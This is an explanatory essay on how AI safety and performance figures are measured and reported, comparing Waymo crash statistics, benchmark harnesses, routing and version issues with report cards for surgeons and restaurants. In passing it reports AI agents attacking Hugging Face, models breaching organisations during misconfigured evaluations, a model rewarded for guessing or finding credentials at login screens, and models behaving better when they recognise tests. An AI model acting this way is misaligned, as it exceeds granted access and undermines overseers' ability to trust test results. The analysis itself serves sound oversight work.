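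Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but the comparison between Waymo and human drivers doesn't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages that don't separate night from day. The results also don't apply to snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo drives.

The unit of counting can also double a rate. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own car's miles, so its rate should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the benchmark makes robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

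### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it publishes its mileage and the federal report numbers for each crash, so others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has also done its own study. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) began with federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. Of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

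Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. By the same rough method as before, the 68% reduction has a range of 60% to 76%. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but even if the researchers had missed a third of the relevant crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been less than half the human one. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its mileage.

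This filtering matters because federal reports include far smaller bumps than police records do. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives an unfiltered federal count of 797 Waymo crashes between March and September 2026. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter. At that pace, the count works out to roughly 8 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

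According to Infobae, critics also argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change safety on current roads. It also points to a study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers. Emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes, whereas Waymo's largest reduction is in crashes at intersections, so braking can't explain most of the difference. It is less certain whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

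Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which could lower the injury rate slightly because nobody is inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

The strongest objection comes from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who told reporters that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances. Crash rates would not include a patient who died in a blocked ambulance. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after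 its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The published comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed this problem.

A long-run average can also hide a recent decline in safety. If a faulty software update had doubled Waymo's injury rate over the latest 10 million of its 220.6 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, and doesn't yet report deaths separately, because smaller samples give less precise results. Language models change far more often than cars do, so a developer that publishes a safety rate for a model should give recent figures as well as the total.

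### How the agent incidents of 2026 became public

Some events are too rare or too varied to summarize with a useful rate, so readers depend on accounts of individual cases. How soon these accounts appear seems to depend largely on who notices the problem.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published full accounts on 26 August. Explaining the attack required evidence from OpenAI. For example, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, which Hugging Face could hardly have established alone.

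Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. A June incident involving an AI agent and a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, became public only in September. A company may need time to discover an incident, investigate it and warn those affected, so these delays of about three months don't prove that anyone hid anything. Publishing the dates of both the incident and its discovery would let readers distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure.

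Who writes these accounts matters as much as when they appear. A developer knows most about what its agents did but has reasons to describe its own mistakes gently. Readers could compare OpenAI's account with the outside reports on Hugging Face. The new state deadlines for incident reports might not have made any of these accounts public sooner, because companies report to officials, not the public.

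### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect cases like these from many sources. Readers can use them to learn that a kind of failure exists, find similar cases, and get a minimum count of the incidents that have occurred. The databases measure trends poorly because nobody knows what share of incidents they contain.

Reported incidents can rise even when actual incidents fall. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and 10% of them become public. The next year only 80 happen, but 25% become public because monitoring improves and journalists take more interest. An incident database would add 10 cases in the first year and 20 in the second. A company that improves its monitoring can look worse for the same reason, which gives it a reason not to monitor thoroughly.

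Dividing incident counts by how much a system is used removes one source of error, but it requires suitable data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried this with incidents involving automated vehicles in the AI Incident Database. The raw count rose by 0.006 incidents per month from 2014 to 2025. The rate per million miles, available only from December 2020 to November 2024, fell slightly. Neither trend was distinguishable from chance (P = 0.775 and 0.274), so the data don't show that these vehicles became safer or more dangerous.

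The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to a figure for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The paper rightly urges caution about this comparison. Counting incidents from several places but miles only from California inflates the rate, as does including near misses and software faults. Incidents missing from the data lower it, and it is hard to tell which error is larger.

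Comparing two databases can sometimes give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. If one lists 60 incidents and another lists 50, with 20 in common, the first contains 40% of the second's incidents. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, there are about 150 in total, although the two databases together list only 90. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, which is unlikely when both rely on the same news stories. Famous cases then appear in both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The method also can't account for incidents that companies keep secret, because these can't appear in either database.

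## Measuring a system instead of a person

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because crashes per mile mean much the same whoever is driving. Many other figures on AI systems look like exam results or death rates among surgeons' patients, and readers tend to interpret them as they would for a person. This can mislead them because a developer can change a system overnight and keep its name, while the surgeon who operated on 200 patients last year is still the same surgeon this year.

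Surgeons' results depend partly on their surroundings. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006) that heart surgeons who had recently operated more at one hospital got better results there, but not at other hospitals where they worked. Changing an AI system's settings takes minutes and can affect its results far more.

### One model, two scores on one day

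ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The main difference was the harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction), so the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons:

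| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness changes the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort, slightly less than the gap between the headline scores, and by 45.1 points at high effort. Effort affects the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the better score.

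Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away an older model's private reasoning after every action. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

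ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. This is sensible, though the same interface may not suit all models equally well. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so discarding it could hurt them more than their rivals. The Provider Adapter score is probably more relevant to customers of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, because those products use the same two settings.

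Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% near the top. On the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, which is still a large improvement but less than the 13 times implied by the outlets' comparison.

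### Filters and routers

Filters can turn one model into two systems, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An older model answers requests Fable blocks, so someone who asks Fable about history and then about viruses may get answers from two models under one name.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI for the earlier Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second if answers from Opus 4.8 counted, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th if every blocked question counted as a failure. The same change moved its overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the overall score would have missed the problem.

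Each GPQA score reflects what some real customers received. Anthropic's own apps switched to the older model automatically, while developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. Neither score measures what Fable 5's underlying model knows about science, because in both cases it did not answer some of the questions.

Routing adds a further complication because the choice of model can change even when the models don't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router that chooses between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models, using signals such as users switching models. Once users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handle their queries.

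In a test of jailbreaks for non-violent crime, GPT-5's fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and its reasoning model 0.5%. If the router sent a random tenth of such requests to the reasoning model, the overall failure rate would be 6.0%. If it sent half, the rate would be 3.6%. Real routing isn't random, and an attacker might word a request to reach the less safe model. A figure for GPT-5 as a whole therefore requires either testing through the router or knowing the share of requests that each model handled.

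The models differ in accuracy too. On short factual questions without web access, the full reasoning model was right 55% of the time and its smaller version 22%. The smaller one gave fewer wrong answers, 26% compared with 40%, because it declined to answer much more often. Users who are switched to the smaller model after reaching the limit may notice the change, but they still see the same name on the screen.

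### Which version the testers had

Developers often keep training a model while testers examine it, so the tests may cover a version that is never released. This caused a dispute in December 2024, when readers noticed that OpenAI's o1 did worse on several benchmarks than the preview version it replaced. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post on Zvi's blog, quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said that some of the benchmarks hadn't used the release version and that it should be better.

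OpenAI tested the 5 December release of o1 for forbidden content, jailbreaks and similar problems. It used a near-final version for outside testers' attacks and for the dangerous-capability tests under its Preparedness Framework. The web version of the system card (OpenAI, 2024) lists which tests used which version, but the *o1 System Card* (2024) warns only that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly". Some critics, for example in *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, went too far in saying that all of o1's safety testing had been on another model.

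The critics still had a point, because the tests that determined whether OpenAI's framework allowed the release were run on the older version. OpenAI judged that the results still applied, since later training had only made the model better at following instructions and formats. This argument is good for tests of knowledge but weaker for tests of agents, because an agent can fail a task by putting a command in the wrong format. Repeating a sample of the agent tasks on the final version would have shown whether the later training affected the results.

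OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* says that the attacks by testers and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final version of the model, and that all other tests used the launched version.

A mismatch between the tested and released versions can also err on the side of caution. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If METR finds that the stronger version can't automate Anthropic's research, the weaker one presumably can't either. With o1, the released model was probably stronger than the tested one, so a reassuring result was less safe to rely on.

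Comparison models can change as well. The GPT-5 system card's figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch. When a model's score differs between two system cards, an update to the model may be the reason.

### Small samples and unrealistic ones

A surgeon with 4 deaths in 200 operations has a death rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. A patient can't tell from this whether the surgeon is much better or much worse than average, and another 200 operations may take years.

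A tester can run an AI system on 20,000 different tasks in a few days. If it fails 2% of them, the interval is only 1.8% to 2.2%, provided the tasks are independent. But these tasks may not be much like real use, whereas the surgeon's 200 operations were on real patients.

Suppose the system fails 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of the test is hard, the system fails 1.95% of the test. If 20% of customers' tasks are hard, it fails 4.8% of them, far outside the interval. A larger test of the same kind would only make the interval narrower around the wrong figure. Reporting failure rates separately for easy and hard tasks would let customers calculate the rate for their own mix of tasks.

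Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports an automated audit in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour. The audit ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. Most were in English, few were very long, and only some began from real sessions. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. A lower score than Mythos 5's is reasonable evidence of improvement, but it doesn't measure the share of customers who will see bad behaviour.

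Tests based on realistic conversations can do better. GPT-5's fast model scored 64% lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the test measured severity and the trials measured frequency, but the test correctly indicated that sycophancy would fall.

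### Copies that fail together

If one surgeon in a group of 50 starts losing patients at twice the usual rate of 2%, the group's rate rises only to 2.04%. If all 50 rely on the same AI system and an update doubles its rate of fatal errors, every patient faces the higher risk. An average failure rate doesn't distinguish scattered errors from errors that all happen on the same day.

Anthropic found a fault of this kind while training Mythos 5.1. Some training exercises put the model in front of a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for getting past. Anthropic then tested its models on new tasks with login screens. Every production model tried to guess or find credentials in 100% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more extreme in about 20%. Every copy of such a model would have the same fault, so an organisation running a thousand copies could not fix the problem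 by removing a few bad ones.

A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a copy of the same model. Two doctors who are each wrong on 5% of cases, independently of each other, would both be wrong on 0.25% of cases. If two copies of a model have the same error rate but their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on about 4% of cases, so the second copy catches only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes.

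Getting a second opinion from another developer's model helps less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options.

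One advantage of shared faults is that a developer can correct every copy at once, while hospitals have to retrain surgeons one at a time. A useful safety report would therefore include the worst day or the worst update as well as the average, along with how quickly the developer fixed the problem.

### Tests designed for people

Developers often compare a model with people to make its score easier to understand, but "human level" can mean several things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that every game was solved by someone, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

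ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It excludes those who gave up, so it is a tougher standard than the performance of an average member of the public. The 96% is a share of levels, so it doesn't mean that Astra beat 96% of people. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize warned against comparing those results with those of its human testers, who had no such tools.

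Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that the methods were generally neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. They propose a checklist for reporting how researchers designed the comparison, recruited the people and analysed the results. Without these details, someone reading a chart may be unable to tell whether a baseline came from three of the researcher's colleagues or from a random sample of professionals.

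Even with a perfect baseline, it can be unclear what a test score means for a model. A law exam works for people partly because someone who can pass it can almost certainly also follow a conversation and remember what a client said an hour ago, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities. Models can have very different patterns of ability from people. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but the model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can play. The harness was partly responsible for the low score, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

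The test's designers made a similar mistake in the other direction. They expected models that solved a game to need many more actions than people. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Astra scored nearly 100%, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals.

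Personality scales are even more doubtful. Florian Dorner and colleagues found in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023) that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Such answers suggest a tendency to agree with statements rather than an unusual personality. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) that some models, especially larger ones trained to follow instructions, gave reliable and valid answers under certain prompts.

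The two findings are compatible, since a model can be consistent under one prompt and not under another. Both concern models that are now old. But a developer who wants to know whether a model flatters users can measure how often it does, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. That is better evidence than an agreeableness score, because researchers would still have to show that the score predicts anything.

### Behaviour under observation

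People often behave better when someone is watching. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic sensors to monitor hand-hygiene dispensers in a hospital, and reported in 2014 that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The sensors let the researchers compare observed behaviour with unobserved behaviour, which most tests of AI models can't do.

Models can recognise tests too, and may learn to do so without anyone intending it, unlike the cars that engineers programmed to detect emissions tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this 2025 model showed signs of knowing it was being tested about 13% of the time in tests by an automated auditor. According to Anthropic's system card, the model generally behaved unusually well after noticing.

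Test awareness in 13% of cases would not by itself distort a result much. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests, testers would measure a rate of 1.74%. At 80% awareness, they would measure 0.4%. But the 13% includes only awareness the model expressed, and a model could recognise a test without saying so.

To investigate how awareness of being tested affected Sonnet 4.5's behavior, Anthropic identified internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part of the model's improvement but not all of it.

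Anthropic's fairly benign interpretation is that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Critics are more worried that a model could hide bad behaviour until it is in use. The experiment supports the first view, since a model hiding a serious problem should have behaved much worse once its awareness of being tested fell. But that awareness may not have been fully suppressed, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had lowered the model's measured rates of deception. For someone deciding whether to rely on the score, how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and use matters more than why it differs.

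This has become more important with newer models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 more often suspects that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Comparing Sonnet 4.5's 13% with a rate from a different set of tests would not show how much awareness has grown, because some scenarios are much more obviously artificial than others. A developer could show the trend by giving old and new models the same scenarios.

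Awareness of a grader during training is a separate measure that readers could easily confuse with this one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its longer programming exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. This is little cause for concern, since exercises are normally graded. Such awareness is more worrying in training exercises on safety and honesty, where the rate was about 5% at the end.

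### The people behind a score

A surgeon's career and private life are good reasons to be careful about publishing the surgeon's death rate. An AI system has neither, so the reasons for keeping its results secret have to be other people's interests, such as protecting the company's trade secrets or its users' privacy.

A system's score can also hide what people did. Readers told only that "Mythos 5.1 guesses passwords" may take this as a fact about the model's character, without learning that people at Anthropic built or bought the exercises that rewarded guessing. They had checked those exercises with older models that weren't capable enough to find the flaws. Anthropic later judged that about half of its computer-use exercises encouraged cheating or left room for it. It temporarily removed that half and improved its checks. These facts are more useful than the score for predicting whether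 the next model will have the same fault.

Customers' choices also affect how a system performs. OpenAI advises software developers to keep a model's reasoning and turn on compaction, the two settings that almost tripled Sol's score. If a bank's engineers leave them off and its assistant performs badly, a published failure rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would lead readers to blame OpenAI for the bank's decision. If the bank's staff act on a wrong answer without checking it, the harm also depends on how much time and training their managers gave them.

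A report can list who trained the model, who chose the settings and filters, and who had the final say over each decision. It doesn't need to name individual employees. A hospital with one radiologist would have to be careful, since a figure for the system and its user would also reflect that radiologist's performance.

### Reporting people and AI together

Many systems only advise, so the result that matters is the joint one. A single figure for joint accuracy is not enough, however. Suppose doctors read 1,000 scans, and the researchers know the correct answer for each:

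| Correct readings | System right (900 scans) | System wrong (100 scans) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| System alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Doctors with the system | 880 | 30 | 910 |

In the last column, doctors with the system beat both the doctors alone and the system alone. But when the system is wrong, its advice halves the doctors' accuracy from 60% to 30%. If it were wrong on 30% of scans at another hospital and the doctors reacted the same way, they would get 77% right with it and 79% without it. At an error rate of 25%, the system would make no difference to their overall accuracy. A buyer can calculate this only if the report separates the cases the system got right from those it got wrong.

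Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating something, such as text. A company that reports only an improvement over unaided staff may therefore be omitting that the system does better without them, or that their checking adds little.

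The experiments mostly measured accuracy, and there can be other reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal responsibility and unusual cases the test didn't cover. A report on joint performance should still give all three results on the same cases, along with how long people took and how often they overruled the system, both correctly and incorrectly.

### Fields that identify what was measured

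Someone who wants to use or repeat a result needs enough information to identify the system. Most of it fits in a short table:

| Field | What to state | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact snapshot, its date, and any differences from the release | o1's near-final version |
| Harness | What the model remembers, its tools, and who designed the software | Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% |
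| Effort and limits | The reasoning setting, time, cost and number of attempts | Astra's 17.5% at low effort |
| Filters and fallback | Which filters were on, and how the tester scored blocked requests | Fable 5's 93.18% and 55.56% |
| Routing | Each model's share of the answers | GPT-5's fast and reasoning models |
| Tasks | Their source, language and difficulty, and how closely they match real use | The mostly English audit of Mythos 5.1 |
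| Human comparison | Who took part, with what tools, and whose results count | The 48% average on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Test awareness | How often the model mentioned a test, and how its behaviour then changed | Sonnet 4.5's 13% |
| People involved | Who configured the system, who ran the test and who made the final decision | Software that discards the model's reasoning |

A headline can't fit nine fields, but it can include the ones that change the number most. For example, it could give Astra's better score in one line as "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, high effort, Provider Adapter harness". With those details, readers would have had reason to be careful about comparing the figure with Sol's 7.8%.

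## What public report cards did in other fields

Companies have published AI safety figures for only a few years, so most of the evidence on the effects of public reporting comes from other fields. The best-studied case is heart surgery in New York State. In 1989 the state began collecting data on deaths after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. It published death rates for named hospitals from December 1990 and for named surgeons from 1992.

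### How risk adjustment works

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them, so New York publishes risk-adjusted death rates. A statistical model first predicts each patient's chance of dying from recorded facts such as other illnesses. The calculation, as *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* describes it, then divides the surgeon's observed death rate by the rate the model expected and multiplies the result by the statewide rate. Suppose the statewide rate is 3% and two surgeons each operate on 200 people:

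| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (1% predicted risk) | 180 | 100 |
| High-risk patients (11% predicted risk) | 20 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 4 | 12 |
| Actual deaths | 5 | 10 |
| Raw death rate | 2.5% | 5% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 3.75% | 2.5% |

Surgeon B loses twice as many patients but has the better adjusted rate, because B's patients were three times as likely to die.

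The model can only adjust for what hospitals record. Suppose B's high-risk patients consist of two groups of 50, with risks of 6% and 16%, and B's surgeons can tell the groups apart at the bedside, but the difference isn't in the recorded data. If B turns away the 16% group, its adjusted rate falls from 2.5% to about 1.5% without any improvement in the surgery. B could instead treat everyone but record 20 of the low-risk patients as high-risk, which would lower the rate to 2.1%.

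### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate for heart bypass surgery had fallen by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. They studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other heart operation at the state's 30 heart-surgery hospitals, and credited the reporting programme with a significant part of the fall. Chassin, who worked with Hannan on related research, writes that the data prompted many hospitals to improve their heart-surgery programmes. In a follow-up, *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, Hannan, Kumar and colleagues found that patient deaths fell for surgeons who did few operations as well as for those who did many.

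The raw death rate fell much less, from 3.52% to 2.78%, or 21%. The rest of the 41% drop comes from the model, which estimated that patients were getting sicker. If Hannan's team used the formula above with one statewide rate for all four years, the figures imply that the average patient's predicted risk rose by about a third between 1989 and 1992. Some of that increase may be real, but the hospitals being evaluated supplied the data, and they had a new reason to record every illness a patient had.

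Deaths also fell where nobody published results. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) looked at Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting. The state's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994, about as much as New York's had. Some evidence suggests that New York still did better than average. A trade newsletter article, *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*, describes a study of Medicare patients in which deaths fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. If the national figure is a guide, more than half of New York's improvement would have happened anyway.

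A more serious objection is that all these studies counted only people who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead followed elderly Americans hospitalized with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so a surgeon's fear of bad figures should hardly affect who is in this group. The study compared trends from 1987 to 1994 in New York and Pennsylvania, which had also begun to publish surgeons' results, with trends in other states.

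They measured patients' illness by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. The chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, and all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery. Both groups waited longer for treatment.

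Insurance claims also cast doubt on the idea that New York's patients were getting sicker. Hospital records implied a large increase in risk, but the claims show that patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania in 1994 had 7% lower hospital costs in the year before surgery than those who had it in 1990. The two measures cover different people and years, so they could both be right, but hospitals had no reason to distort the cost data.

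Sicker patients, whom the report cards were supposed to help most, had worse outcomes. Their readmissions with heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also became more common among sicker patients. The evidence on deaths was weaker, as they rose among sicker patients in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in the other.

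When Dranove and colleagues applied the same method only to people who had a bypass, they found that the death rate within a year was about one percentage point lower, much as the earlier studies had found. Report cards therefore appeared harmful or beneficial depending on which patients the analysis included.

The size of the harm is somewhat hard to explain. For every 100 sicker heart attack patients, about 1.5 fewer had an angioplasty and roughly 2 more were readmitted with heart failure. The missing procedures can't account for all the extra readmissions, even if each would have prevented one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care caused the rest, which is plausible, but their data can only partly show it. Only two states had these report cards, so other changes there could also have affected the results. The study covers at most the first four years, before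 poor surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

Doctors' accounts support the finding on selection. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), finds both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases. Publication may have made hospitals better at bypass surgery while making some of the sickest patients less likely to get it.

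### Named surgeons in England

British heart surgeons were very cautious when they first published results for individual surgeons. According to *Factures which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, their society's 2003 report left out exact death rates and said only whether each surgeon was within the 99.99% confidence interval of the national average. If the average death rate were 2%, a surgeon with 200 patients would be expected to have 4 deaths and would need at least 12 to fall above that interval. The Guardian then used freedom-of-information law to get the surgeons' figures and published them.

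In June 2013 the English health service extended named reporting to other specialties, including bowel cancer surgery. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, avoided the weakness of the early New York studies by following all 111,431 patients in a national audit who were diagnosed with bowel cancer over four years. They found no sign that surgeons avoided difficult cases:

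| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Operations classed as urgent or emergency, which don't count in a surgeon's figures | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

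The 95% interval for the change in the share of patients who had major surgery runs from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of 0.5, so widespread avoidance of surgery is unlikely. About 180 fewer patients died after planned surgery than would have died at the earlier rate. Deaths were already declining, which explains part of the difference, but they fell faster after publication began (P = 0.03). Deaths after urgent surgery, which the published figures left out, did not fall.

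However, the share of planned operations on patients whose cancer had spread did fall, from 9.6% to 7.2%, which is consistent with avoidance. In 2013, though, the audit changed how it recorded the spread of cancer, and the records became less complete. LSHTM, the university where several of the researchers work, also notes that a before-and-after study can't firmly establish cause and effect.

English surgeons may have behaved better than American ones because cheating was harder. Audit staff entered the clinical data, which surgeons could not edit, and the death data came from national records. Other British figures have been easier to manipulate. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* describes a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of hospital deaths recorded under palliative care, and attributes it to hospitals adjusting to how their expected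 deaths were calculated.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Advocates of disclosure simpler than surgical report cards have often pointed to restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. Jin and Leslie concluded in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The mechanism was easy to believe because diners could read the grade at the door and walk away.

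The finding on illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with much more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. If an outbreak raises cases from the usual 100 to 125, they will fall by 20% when it ends, even if restaurants change nothing.

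Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and saw the same apparent effect. They also found that the original study had left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. Because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, a short study can easily find an effect that isn't there. Their improved methods avoided this problem but were too imprecise to detect even a fairly large benefit, so grading may still have prevented some illness.

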